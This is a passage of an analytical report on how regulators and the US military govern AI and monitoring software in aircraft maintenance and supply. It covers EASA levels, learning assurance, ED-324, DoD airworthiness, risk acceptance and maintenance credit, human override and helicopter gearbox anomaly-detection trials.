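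EASA set out guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in its concept paper of March 2024. The full scheme divides each level above 0 in two. The examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from EASA.

| Level | What the AI does | The user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Marks a suspicious area on an X-ray |
| 1B | Helps the user decide | Full | Recommends a new bearing |
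| 2A | Decides and acts as the user directs | Full | Books inspections under a planner's instructions |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Rearranges repairs across a fleet while a planner supervises |
| 3A | Decides and acts with safeguards, and alerts a person when necessary | Limited, after an alert | Grounds aircraft overnight and calls an engineer in unusual cases |
| 3B | Decides and acts unsupervised | None | Clears aircraft with no review |

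Secondary accounts draw the lines differently. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation-training press, the head of training at a flight school separates 3A from 3B by whether a person can override the AI. That is a fair shorthand, but it could wrongly suggest that the ability to override is what makes a system Level 3A, when users can already override Level 2 systems. The bigger change at Level 3 is that there may be nobody watching, since EASA (2026) describes Level 3 operations in which the user is either remote or absent.

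EASA's levels don't separate cautious actions from risky ones. Two supervised programs, one that grounds helicopters and one that releases them for flight, would both be Level 2, though wrongly releasing a helicopter is far more dangerous than wrongly grounding one. The safety assessment, which EASA uses as an additional criterion, has to account for that difference.

The 2024 guidance includes two maintenance use cases. One schedules corrosion inspections based on how an aircraft has flown, and the other looks for damage in X-ray, ultrasonic and thermal images. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller's 2025 presentation for the agency, also lists support for visual inspection and troubleshooting. All of these fit Level 1 as long as a person makes the decision. A corrosion program that estimates risk would be 1A, and one that proposes an inspection date would be 1B. A program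 that moved the date itself under a planner's supervision would be Level 2, and postponing a required inspection would also need maintenance credit.

Much maintenance software is a tool that an approved organisation uses on the ground, rather than part of the aircraft. Under EASA's test, such a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If staff rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the tool should be qualified in proportion to the risk.

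The test is stricter than it first appears, because an inspector can review every alarm while the organisation still relies entirely on the software for most of its images. Suppose software examines 1,000 X-rays and flags 50, and an inspector looks only at those 50. Any crack the software missed would be in the other 950, which nobody has checked.

### Why ordinary software assurance does not fit

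Conventional aviation software starts from written requirements. Engineers turn each requirement into code, trace every part of the code back to a requirement, and check that their tests exercise all the code. This works well for a threshold alarm. The requirement might be to warn when vibration exceeds 3 units, and a line of code makes that comparison. One test above the threshold and one below it exercise both outcomes.

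A neural network instead multiplies its inputs by thousands or millions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted to fit past examples. No weight stands for a pit in a bearing's outer ring, so engineers can't trace any weight to a requirement about pits. The usual coverage measure also stops being useful, because full coverage reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle another gearbox. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

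The three engineers, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, argue that learned models are not random, because a trained model responds consistently to similar inputs. The difficulty is that its logic comes from correlations in the data and not from requirements that a person wrote. In its special condition for machine-learning systems, the UK CAA lists related problems, including unintended functions and limits on how well people can understand a complex model.

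EASA's approach is "learning assurance", which shifts much of the evidence from the code to the data and the training. The applicant defines the conditions in which the model will operate, collects data that represent them, and keeps separate sets for training and testing. Engineers train the model, freeze it and test it, then check that moving it to the aircraft or ground computer hasn't changed its behaviour. They record the process so that an investigator can trace a given version of the model to its data.

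It is hard to collect data that covers all the operating conditions. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) explains that EASA suggests dividing the conditions into small boxes and checking that each contains enough data. For a gearbox monitor, engineers might divide shaft speed, torque, temperature, airspeed and weight into ten ranges each, which makes 100,000 boxes. With ten variables, there would be 10 billion. Some boxes describe impossible flights, but engineers would have to justify leaving them out. Even a box with enough data might include none from worn bearings.

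EASA also wants a measurable limit on how much worse the model could do on new cases than in testing. In the simplest version, a model gets a share e of n independent test cases wrong. With 95% confidence, its true error rate is then below

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

For 10,000 cases and a 2% error rate, the limit is about 3.2%. That would support a claim that errors stay below 5%, but not a claim about errors of 1 in 10,000. Shrinking the margin alone to 1 in 10,000 would take about 150 million cases. Tighter formulas exist for very rare errors, but they also assume that the test cases resemble those in service.

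For now, EASA accepts learned components only below the two highest software assurance levels, and it does not relax the requirements even when a component is a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect EASA to revisit these limits as the methods improve.

### What NPA 2025-07 asks for

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules in November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. In its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency says it intends to amend the regulation on continuing airworthiness, which contains Part-145, and lists maintenance organisations among those affected.

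The proposal covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary from a drone-training site, applicants would grade each hazard on a five-step scale from fatalities to no effect and meet a matching assurance level. According to the summary, the proposal excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that learn while in operation, and AI tools that verify other work without an independent human check.

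Under these exclusions, a machine learning program that only adds alerts about our bearing, while mechanics continue every inspection, could probably qualify. If it replaced the inspection of a bearing whose failure could stop the rotor, it probably would not yet qualify, because missing a fault could be catastrophic.

On human factors, EASA asks that the person have a workable role, training, clear responsibility and the means to override the system and recover from its errors. It accepts that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. This agrees with Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, though meeting a design requirement is weaker evidence that oversight works than watching technicians catch real errors. EASA's ethics assessment also covers de-skilling, which is a concern if inspectors stop practising on unflagged X-rays.

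Developers and regulators need explanations with enough technical detail to find the cause of a fault in the model, while users need information they can act on in time. For a gearbox alert, this information might be the vibration trend, the frequency at which energy has appeared, and a warning that the sensor's recent readings are unreliable. A list of network weights would not help maintenance staff, and a fluent account of a bearing fault would help only if it reflected how the model had reached its result.

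The 2025 proposal is a general framework and isn't yet binding. Unmanned Airspace, a trade publication, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to build the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The second proposal matters more to a maintenance manager because it should show how the requirements fit with Part-145. EASA had apparently not published it by September. The newest item on the agency's consultation list in July 2026 was a proposal on aerodromes, and its September paper lists only the first AI proposal.

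EASA already applies its concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular design. In June 2026 it released a third issue of the concept paper for comment. The new issue adds Level 3 and more kinds of AI, but it does not authorise anyone to use Level 3.

### A standard still in draft

The industry standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly developing a standard that applicants could follow to prove that a learned component is acceptable. It is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, and it supplements the existing aviation standards.

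The draft treats one or more models and the data processing they need as a single "machine learning constituent", which marks off the part of the system that engineers can't trace line by line. Engineers set requirements for the constituent's performance and data, develop and test it under the new standard, then return to ordinary methods to integrate it with the rest of the system.

According to SAE International and EUROCAE's presentation of the draft standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed in service. An applicant can't use it for functions above assurance level C, the level for failures with "major" but not hazardous or catastrophic effects. It also leaves out human factors and information security, so a model could meet the standard and still present its warnings in a way that technicians ignore.

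The draft is also poorly suited to much maintenance software. It covers equipment on aircraft and in air traffic management, while many diagnostic programs run on a maintenance organisation's ground computers. Parts of the method would apply to these programs, but compliance wouldn't establish whether one could replace an inspection.

The committee received about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot and missed its planned publication date of June 2026. As of October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December. A separate report on human factors has the same status and target.

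### Learned and learning systems

The FAA started later than EASA and has worked from individual applications rather than a general framework. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers train and then freeze, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The agency wants to begin with learned systems.

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. If a model that monitors gearbox vibration is frozen, every helicopter runs the same version, and a fault missed on one is evidence about all of them. If each helicopter's model adjusts itself after every flight, a fleet of 100 soon has 100 different models, none identical to the one the regulator approved. If a fault develops slowly, a self-adjusting model could also come to classify the rising vibration as normal.

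A supplier that retrains its model every month and sends out a new frozen version is still providing learned AI, but has to assess each change. Vibration monitoring is harder to classify when the system sets an alert threshold from an individual helicopter's early readings, because the threshold adapts to that aircraft while the rule for setting it stays fixed. Freezing the threshold after an initial period would avoid most of the problem.

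In the first FAA case that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to recommend a cruising altitude, and the pilot decided whether to follow it. The company and the FAA agreed on what evidence about the network's design, training data and test results would be acceptable. The function has a low assurance level because bad advice has only minor effects. The case is a useful precedent for documenting a learned model, but a weak one for a model that could miss a gearbox fault, which no pilot could be expected to notice.

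The roadmap also holds the people who design and develop AI accountable, and warns against treating AI as a person. The mechanic can then sign off the work while the manufacturer remains responsible for the model. But the roadmap does not settle how the two should share the blame when both relied on the same faulty reading.

### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

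The Act applies to aviation mostly through the sector's own rules. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write rules on AI safety components. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response. An aircraft mechanic's ability to override a program will therefore depend on how EASA and the Commission translate Article 14 into maintenance rules.

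In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the EU's definition of "safety component". Software now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes software intended solely for purposes such as optimising performance or improving service efficiency.

A program sold to find gearbox cracks would have a safety function, but the same program sold only to reduce downtime might not, even if planners used it to postpone repairs. Suppliers therefore have a reason to describe their products in commercial terms. This loophole is limited in aviation because an operator still needs approval to drop a required inspection.

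The same regulation postponed the Act's high-risk requirements. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I. For aircraft maintenance, the dates of EASA's second proposal and the rules that follow it probably matter more.

### The pilots' objection

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people "must remain the sole decision-making authority" in safety-critical work. It warns against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority at the technology's present stage. It says AI should meet the same standards as any other system in areas including maintenance, and considers "black box" systems unsuitable because people can't trace their reasoning.

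EASA also rejects lower standards for AI, but it sets different limits. It grades systems by their authority and safety impact, allows low-risk uses to advance sooner, and for now keeps continuous learning and the most critical functions out of safety-related systems. Because its scheme includes levels at which software makes decisions, the pilots have some reason to worry that today's limits will change.

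On a strict reading, the association's position would stop a learned model from grounding a helicopter by itself. Yet simple vibration limits on rotors and external shafts already come close to grounding helicopters by themselves, and few people would want a manager to be free to ignore them. The difference is that a technician can see which limit the vibration exceeded, but may have no way to tell whether a learned model has detected a real fault or is reflecting a quirk in its training data.

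That objection justifies requiring better evidence before an AI system's decision to ground an aircraft is made hard to lift, but it is a weak reason to forbid groundings that a technician can lift after an inspection. It applies much more strongly to software that clears aircraft to fly.

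## Military rules on grounding, release and resupply

Armed forces approve their own aircraft for flight, and a commander may accept a danger for a mission that an airline could not accept to keep to its timetable. Military rules therefore have to cover decisions about whether to fly an aircraft with a known fault, even a serious one, whereas civil rules allow such flights only when the fault is minor.

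### Who approves, grounds and clears

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Airworthiness Policy* (2024), the Army, Navy and Air Force departments each appoint an airworthiness authority, who must be a general, an admiral or a civilian of similar rank. The authority assesses each aircraft design and must approve it before the aircraft flies. The staff who manage this process must be independent enough of the buying office and of operational pressure to be objective. They may start from an FAA certificate, but must address any difference between civil and military use, such as a transport plane flying low over mountains.

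An airworthiness approval covers a particular configuration, including its software. The Department of the Air Force's *Airworthiness* (2024) applies to any change, even a temporary one, in the function of software already in service, so a retrained model aboard an aircraft would need assessment. The Defense Department defines an "air system" to include the aircraft's support systems. The airworthiness policy may therefore cover diagnostic software on a squadron's ground computer. In civil aviation, such software is often treated as a tool of the maintenance organisation.

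Even when a helicopter's design has been approved, whether it is fit to fly on a given day depends on its maintenance record. The battle-damage manual *Bell Oh 58a* explains the US Army's status symbols, in which a red X means that the aircraft has a defect and is unsafe to fly. In the Air Force, which uses the same symbol, only maintainers whom a commander has put on a special roster may clear it.

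Senior commanders decide whether to ground a whole fleet. The general who heads Air Force Materiel Command is the service's airworthiness authority and advises the commanders of the flying forces on grounding. A commander can also order a stand-down, which keeps crews from flying but doesn't change the status of their aircraft. Department of the Air Force rules require whoever grounded the aircraft to approve the return to normal operations.

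If the Air Force treated a program as the grounding authority, a literal reading of that last rule would also give the program the power to lift the grounding, so its authority would not be one-way. It would be safer to name an officer as the authority and let the program ground aircraft under that officer's standing order. The officer could then lift the grounding after an inspection.

Canada places the authority closer to flight operations. Under the Department of National Defence's *DAOD 2015-0, Airworthiness*, the defence minister is legally responsible for military aviation safety, and the Chief of the Defence Staff has made the commander of the air force the Airworthiness Authority. This makes accountability clear, but the same officer must answer for both flying the missions and keeping the aircraft safe. The American arrangement gives the role to the command that equips and supports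 the fleet, which reduces the conflict between those duties but doesn't eliminate it.

### Accepting a known risk

The US military can approve an aircraft with known hazards if the right official has accepted the remaining risk. Under the standard MIL-STD-882E, engineers grade each hazard's severity and probability, which together determine whether the risk is high, serious, medium or low. In programmes that buy and develop aircraft, the service's top acquisition official accepts high risks, a programme executive officer accepts serious ones, and the programme manager accepts medium and low ones.

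The accuracy of a monitoring system can therefore determine who has to sign. Suppose a bearing fault would destroy a helicopter, and the monitor misses 5% of such faults, which leaves a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing the aircraft during its life. Under the standard, that probability is "remote" and the risk is "serious". If tests then show that the monitor misses 50%, the chance rises to 1 in 500. The probability is now "occasional", the risk is "high", and the decision moves up to the top acquisition official. Nobody can tell which official should decide without a measured miss rate.

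In April 2024 the Air Force issued a memorandum, valid for at most a year, that reduced how often high risks had to be accepted during testing. Major programmes had needed several such acceptances. Under the memorandum, the acquisition official would accept the risks inherent in the design once, before the first flight, and test commanders would manage the risks of testing. The programme office would report new high risks immediately, and the official would review the list of risks at least once a year. According to the memorandum, a related change for contractor-owned aircraft improved the time taken by software updates on the T-7A training jet by 77%.

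Faster updates are useful, but a yearly review suits hardware better than machine-learning software. A supplier that retrains a model every month could release twelve versions between reviews, and the official would learn that one of them misses more faults only if somebody tested it and noticed.

Commanders also have some freedom in emergencies. When a timely assessment isn't possible, the Department of Defense requires airworthiness authorities to give commanders a way to fly missions with practical precautions. An older Army maintenance manual, *TM 1-1500-328-23*, lets commanders postpone essential maintenance case by case in an emergency, which never includes training. They must record the exception and ground the aircraft again as soon as the emergency ends.

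A commander may overrule a warning even while believing it. A technician who closes an alert about a helicopter's bearing thinks the bearing is sound, but a commander who sends the helicopter to collect casualties may think the bearing is failing and the casualties matter more. In flight, the crew may make this judgement instead, as they did under the Osprey's landing rules. Maintenance software should record the two kinds of override separately. If it records both as "alert rejected", a model later trained on those records will learn to treat some real faults as false alarms.

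### The policy on condition-based maintenance

The Pentagon wants its services to rely much more on monitoring. The Department of Defense's *Condition-Based Maintenance Plus for Materiel Maintenance* (DoDI 4151.22, 2020) makes maintenance "based on evidence of need" a primary strategy for weapons and equipment. New programmes must include it when analysis shows it would improve availability or cut costs. Older equipment gets it where that is feasible and worth the money.

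This analysis is the airlines' reliability-centred maintenance, which a Department of Defense manual (2024) confirms is the basis of the policy. The analysis compares monitoring with other ways of managing a failure, and a fixed replacement date is sometimes better.

DoDI 4151.22 mentions artificial intelligence only in its glossary, in a list of tools that also includes embedded sensors and automated test equipment. The instruction sets no minimum accuracy for predictions and doesn't specify who may reject one. It directs the services to monitor safety as well as cost, but safety is not among the measures it lists for new programmes, which are availability, reliability, cost and the ratio of scheduled to unscheduled maintenance.

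A bad program could improve that ratio. Suppose a fleet has 40 scheduled removals of parts a year and 60 unscheduled ones. A program full of false alarms adds 40 needless removals, which count as scheduled because they are planned in advance. The ratio doubles from 0.67 to 1.33, although the program has prevented no failures. The waste should eventually show up in the cost figures, but the services would see it sooner if they counted how many of the removed parts were healthy.

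Two less prominent requirements have more bearing on authority. Monitoring must keep working locally when a unit has little or no network connection, and programme managers should buy rights to the data or negotiate access to it. A squadron that can't see its own vibration data, or can read it only through a supplier's remote server, has no practical way to dispute the supplier's diagnosis.

### How an Army indicator earns credit

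The Army has its own version of the maintenance credit that civil regulators grant. Its aviation handbook on the subject, ADS-79, first appeared in 2009. Engineers set many of the maintenance intervals it could change long before the aircraft had monitoring. The paper *Cost-Wise Readiness Enabled Through Condition Based Maintenance Plus (CBM+)* describes these intervals as often "extraordinarily conservative" for that reason.

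According to the U.S. Army's *ADS-79D-HDBK, Aeronautical Design Standard* (2013), a credit can shorten a part's installed life as well as lengthen it, and must not increase the aircraft's baseline risk. The handbook's methods are suggestions, so a programme can propose others. Cruce and Lewis (2010), in *Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook*, set out the tests in the second edition. (The Army has revised the handbook since, including in 2016.)

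If mechanics must overhaul a gearbox every 1,000 hours, for example, the Army can lengthen the interval in steps, but only to 2,000 hours. Engineers generally have to take apart at least five gearboxes first and confirm that the vibration indicator matched the actual damage. A part can exceed its original fatigue limit only if the monitor reliably detects the fault and the part won't fail within two download intervals. At the UK CAA's 25-hour maximum for civil operators, that would mean at least 50 hours of warning.

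Engineers need at least three correct detections of every credible way the gearbox can fail before they can drop the fixed interval and overhaul it only when its condition requires it. They can get these detections by damaging parts deliberately or by waiting for faults to develop in service, which may take years. The system should detect 90% of early faults, with a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%.

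If each test is scored only as a detection or a miss, three detections in three tests show with 95% confidence only that the system catches more than 37% of such faults. Showing 90% would take 29 detections in a row. Army engineers get more information from each test by measuring how far the indicator moves, and three cases are enough only if a fault shifts it by at least three standard deviations. This is a reasonable use of scarce broken gearboxes, but it assumes that faults in service will move the indicator about as far as the three test faults did. Engineers can often defend that assumption for a measurement with a known physical cause, but it is harder to defend for a neural network's score, because the network may respond unpredictably to a kind of damage that was not in its training data.

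The 5% limit is also ambiguous. Cruce and Lewis apply it in one place to indications of faults that don't exist, and in another to false positives when mechanics remove the part. If 5% of healthy readings trigger an alert and 1 reading in 1,000 comes from a faulty gearbox, fewer than 1 alert in 50 is real. If 5% of the removed gearboxes are healthy, 19 out of 20 removals are justified. A contract that says only "5% false alarms" could let a supplier choose the easier meaning.

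Some of the Army's other rules are also cautious. Software that recognises manoeuvres to estimate fatigue should identify at least 97% of them, and should record a harsher manoeuvre when it misidentifies one or can't identify it with confidence. When usage data are missing, engineers use the hard flying that the designers assumed, so a broken monitor can shorten a part's useful life but not extend it. Using the fatigue example from civil credit, suppose a part has flown 5,000 hours and the monitor recorded 4,500 of them. The recorded hours use 56.25% of the part's life at the measured rate, and the other 500 use 10% at the assumed rate. The total is 66.25%, compared with 62.5% if the monitor had recorded every hour.

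The Army's colour codes also prescribe actions. Yellow means watch and prepare, orange means schedule the repair, and red means ground the aircraft. Cruce and Lewis nevertheless insist that an aircraft must be allowed to fly when its monitoring system isn't working. That made sense while the monitor only added warnings to a full set of inspections. But if the Army has extended an overhaul interval because of the monitor, the old interval should apply again when the monitor is out of service for long, since the reason for the extension is gone.

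Cruce and Lewis call the validation of indicators "inherently a government function". A supplier may write the plan and the software, but the Army decides whether the evidence justifies a credit.

### Why the autonomous weapons directive doesn't apply

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the Pentagon's best-known rule about machines that act by themselves, but it doesn't cover a program that grounds a jet or orders a gearbox. The 2023 edition deals with weapons that can select and engage targets, and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. It excludes unarmed platforms. Choosing a part isn't a use of force, even when the part is for a bomber. The directive could matter to maintainers if they changed an autonomous weapon's software, because a change to how the weapon behaves can require new testing.

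More general policies apply, though several have changed. In 2020 the Defense Department adopted the principles that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable in both combat and non-combat work. These principles suit maintenance well but are too broad to determine who may cancel an alert.

In January 2025 President Trump revoked the previous administration's main executive order on AI. That April the White House budget office replaced its rules on federal agencies' use of AI with memorandum M-25-21. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it and arrange human oversight. The category includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect safety, which seems to include a program that clears helicopters to fly.

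The memorandum exempts national security systems, however, which include some maintenance and supply software. Under federal law, a system qualifies if it is critical to the direct fulfilment of military missions, unless it is a routine business application, such as logistics. The memorandum therefore probably covers a warehouse's reordering program but not a program that allocates ammunition during a battle, although mistakes by the latter would be far more dangerous.

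The department's AI strategy of January 2026 emphasizes speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked for the latest commercial models to be available to the armed forces within 30 days of their public release. That may be fine for drafting a work order that a mechanic will check, but it doesn't fit the Army's method of earning credit, which can require years of teardowns for a single indicator. The strategy also restated what the department means by responsible AI, which leaves some doubt about how much weight the 2020 principles still carry. The airworthiness and risk-acceptance rules are firmer protection because they apply to a dangerous change whether or not anyone calls it AI.

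### Who approves supplies

American military requests carry a priority number from 01 (highest) to 15. The number combines the importance of the unit, which higher authorities rate from I to V, with the urgency of the need, which the unit rates A, B or C. An A rating means that the unit can't perform its mission without the item, and a C rating means that the request is routine. For a unit rated III, the three urgencies give priorities 03, 06 and 13. A routine request from a unit rated I gets 11, so it ranks behind an A request from a unit rated V, which gets 08.

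The system works only if units report urgency honestly, so commanders are supposed to review category A requests personally and delegate the review of category B requests in writing. Supply managers then release the stock, and movement control staff assign transport and routes according to the commander's priorities. A theatre commander can also redirect supplies from one service to another.

A program that fills in the urgency code can affect which parts are supplied first, even if it never approves a request. If it marked a filter as A instead of C, the filter could move ahead of another unit's rotor blade, and the form would still look properly completed to staff.

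The Army's main manual on supply and support, Field Manual 4-0, treats prediction as essential. In *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge*, Olsen (2026), an Army colonel, says the manual calls on commanders and logistics staff to use shared data and forecasts to anticipate shortages instead of reacting to them. In his example, a system forecasts that a company will need fuel in 18 hours and recommends that the commander place fuel at a certain location in advance. The commander still makes the decision, and nothing in Olsen's account of the manual gives software the authority to send the fuel.

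Olsen argues that logistics is a lower-risk setting for building trust in AI because its decisions concern readiness and resupply rather than lethal action. He is right about spare parts at a home base, but a wrong fuel forecast in a war can leave vehicles stranded under fire or send a convoy down a dangerous road unnecessarily. The system he describes is still a prototype, and he expects later exercises to include "autonomous resupply orchestration", which would make the distinction between advice and action much more important.

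### Should a part order be able to execute itself?

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that people should be able to contest, trace and escalate an AI system's output, and that the output should not be carried out automatically. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiments. It warns mainly that a supplier can alter, restrict or withdraw a model after a military has come to depend on it, and cites the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military uses of the company's models. It recommends keeping models replaceable and leaving routing, rules, records and final approval under the state's control.

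The paper states its ban on self-execution in more than one way. The narrow version covers only "kinetic, coercive, or strategically consequential action", which clearly excludes a hydraulic filter. Elsewhere, the paper requires human approval for any "operationally consequential" action and describes a workflow in which models produce no executable commands. Under this broader version, a person would have to approve every filter.

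For a cheap part, this would be a waste of time. Review is worth its cost when

e × c × L > r

Here e is the share of orders that are wrong, c the share of wrong orders that the reviewer catches, L the loss from a wrong order and r the cost of one review. Suppose that 2% of filter orders are wrong, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong ones, a wrong order costs $50 to send back, and a review takes $5 of a clerk's time. Each review saves 80 cents on average, which is less than it costs, so the order should go through without review. For a gearbox, where a wrong order might waste $3,000 in freight and handling, a review saves $48 on average at the same error and catch rates and is clearly worth doing.

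When stock is short, the cost of an order is a poor measure of the loss it causes. If only one gearbox is left in the theatre, ordering it for one squadron takes it from another, and a commander should make that choice even if shipping is free. A commander should also decide on any order marked as top urgency. Many cheap, routine orders can together empty a depot, for example if a faulty sensor update leads a program to order 300 filters in one morning.

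A sensible rule would let the program order common parts at routine priority, up to a fleet-wide daily limit for each part, and send everything else to a person. The paper's other three conditions would still apply: each order would include the model's version and the reading that prompted it, a clerk could cancel the order before it shipped, and anything over the limit would go to a supply officer.

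The program should have less freedom to cancel orders than to place them. If it orders an unnecessary filter, somebody will notice the extra one on the shelf, but if it cancels an order for a filter that is needed, the mistake may go unnoticed until a mechanic needs the part.

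## Tests of diagnostic systems on recorded and seeded faults

Maintenance credit and risk acceptance depend on how often a monitoring system misses a fault. Engineers can estimate the miss rate by replaying data from an aircraft with a known fault, by running a new system alongside the old one in a working fleet, or by testing a damaged part on a rig.

The UK CAA has sponsored all three kinds of test on helicopters. One reason was an incident in 2002, when a detector found a metal chip in the main gearbox of a Super Puma, a type used for offshore flights. Mechanics removed the gearbox and found a large crack in the bevel pinion, one of its main gears, but the vibration monitor had issued no alert. According to the CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), such a crack doesn't normally shed metal, and it was luck that a second crack produced the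 chip. In 2004 the CAA hired GE Aviation, an equipment manufacturer, to develop a better detector with Bristow Helicopters, which flew 15 Super Pumas.

### Learning from healthy gearboxes

*Intelligent Management of Helicopter HUMS Data* (Azzam and Harrison, 1999), a study for the CAA, tried both learning from labelled faults and anomaly detection. The CAA concluded that the shortage of failure examples would probably always limit the first method, so GE Aviation used anomaly detection.

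Its system starts from indicators the existing monitor has already calculated, such as the strength of the vibration from meshing gear teeth. Software removes impossible values and isolated spikes, then prepares two versions of the data. The first keeps each reading as it is, and a model trained on it can detect a gearbox that differs from the rest of the fleet. The second subtracts the median of the gearbox's own past readings from each reading, so a reading of 7 from a gearbox that usually reads 4 becomes 3. A model trained on these differences can detect a gearbox that has changed.

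The main models combine eight indicators, so each reading is a point in an eight-dimensional space. A single bell curve fits these points badly because every gearbox has its own normal level. The engineers therefore added several together:

p(x) = w₁g₁(x) + w₂g₂(x) + … + wₖgₖ(x)

Here x is the set of eight indicators, each g is a bell-shaped cluster with its own centre and spread, and the weights w add up to 1. The value of p is high where the fleet's readings are dense and low where they are sparse. GE Aviation turns this value into a "fitness score", and a low score means the reading is unusual.

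Combining indicators can reveal a problem that none of them shows alone. If two indicators normally rise together, a reading with one high and the other low is odd even if both are within their usual ranges. Combining indicators also creates a new kind of doubtful alert. In 2008 the system repeatedly issued alerts for an input shaft even though none of its indicators was abnormal. The engineers traced the alerts to an unusual relation between two of the indicators. They never found out what caused it, and judged that no action was necessary.

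The training data contained unnoticed faults, which a model might learn to treat as normal. To address this, the engineers gave the model more clusters than it needed, then removed those that carried little information about gearboxes in general. They set the estimated share of bad data at 8%, above the usual 1% or 2%, because faulty sensors and wiring were so common in this fleet.

The last step is to set the alert threshold. At first, each model had its own threshold, based on the lowest scores in the training fleet, and the system issued an alert when three of the last four readings fell below it. The engineers later generated artificial outliers from each model and used them to convert its scores to a common scale from 0 to 1, with an alert threshold of 0.9.

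The number on this scale, which GE Aviation calls the "probability of anomaly", is not the probability of a fault, because a loose sensor cable can push it to 1. The earlier base-rate calculation still applies to any alert about a rare fault.

When the engineers replayed the data from the cracked pinion, the score became clearly abnormal about 40 hours before mechanics removed the gearbox. The CAA now allows at most 25 hours between downloads, so staff would have had at least one chance to see the warning. This is a good result because no single indicator had stood out clearly from the fleet. But the crack was a main reason for the project, and the engineers knew about it when they designed the system. One detection in one attempt is also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate as low as 5%.

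### Two trials in a working fleet

Bristow used the system alongside its existing monitor in 2006 and again, after GE Aviation had rebuilt the models, in 2008.

| | 2006 trial | 2008 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing monitor | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the new system | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Alerts per 100 flying hours, existing monitor | 13.9 | 15.8 |
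| Alerts per 100 flying hours, new system | 14.9 | 13.6 |

The new system did not greatly reduce the number of alerts. Its lead in 2008 is also uncertain, because the table counts the existing monitor's alerts before they pass through a new filter that could hide some of them from staff.

The better argument for the new system is that it found six faults the existing monitor had missed, among the 15 cases GE Aviation described from the first trial. Five were faults in the monitoring equipment itself, such as bad sensors and wiring, and the sixth was a possible gearbox fault. Finding a bad sensor is useful, because a gearbox with a dead sensor isn't monitored, but it's different from finding damage to the gearbox, such as a crack.

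The new system also missed damage to tail-rotor hinge bearings that the existing monitor had detected. A change of grease had damaged bearings on other aircraft too, and the engineers suspected that the model had learned from data affected by the same problem. If so, the fault was common enough in the training data to look normal. The engineers added models that used only the shaft's vibration, which detected the damage when the data was replayed.

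The existing monitor had a similar weakness. Staff normally reset its thresholds after investigating an alert, so it could stop issuing alerts for a gearbox that was permanently abnormal. The new system kept issuing them in such cases because it compared each gearbox with the fleet.

It is much harder to say how many of the alerts were right. GE Aviation counted a fault as correctly identified if Bristow decided that maintenance was necessary and the readings then returned to normal. But replacing a healthy gearbox can also bring readings back to normal. In March 2008, for example, Bristow removed an accessory gearbox on which only the new system had issued alerts. The readings recovered, and Bristow asked the manufacturer, Eurocopter, what it had found inside, but had received no answer by the end of the trial. Bristow obtained no teardown report for any rejected component in either trial,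 and the CAA describes this lack of feedback as a serious obstacle to developing such systems.

GE Aviation also calculated what would have happened in 2008 with a threshold of 0.98. Alerts would have fallen by 61%, to 587, and 14 of the 15 cases it had selected from 2007 and 2008 would still have triggered one. The higher threshold thus keeps most of the known detections. The calculation does not show how many faults either threshold misses, because the selected cases could not have included a fault that neither system detected.

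### Tail rotors and very short warnings

The CAA's *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012) describes a harder test of the method, which included two accidents and one serious incident. In July 2002 a tail-rotor blade broke on a Canadian military Bell 412 after a small nick grew into a crack. GE Aviation built seven models from a database of more than 50 aircraft and ranked each aircraft by its most abnormal score. The accident aircraft ranked between 3rd and 13th across the models, and 9th on average, so staff working down the list would have had to deal with about eight other aircraft first. Most of the more extreme scores came from sensor faults.

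Those sensor faults also distorted the statistics. In one model, the accident aircraft's score was 0.29 standard deviations below the fleet average. When the engineers recalculated the average and standard deviation without the top and bottom 2.5% of scores, the same score was 11 standard deviations below average, although the aircraft's rank didn't change. Reporting only one of these figures could make the same detection look like either a failure or a clear success.

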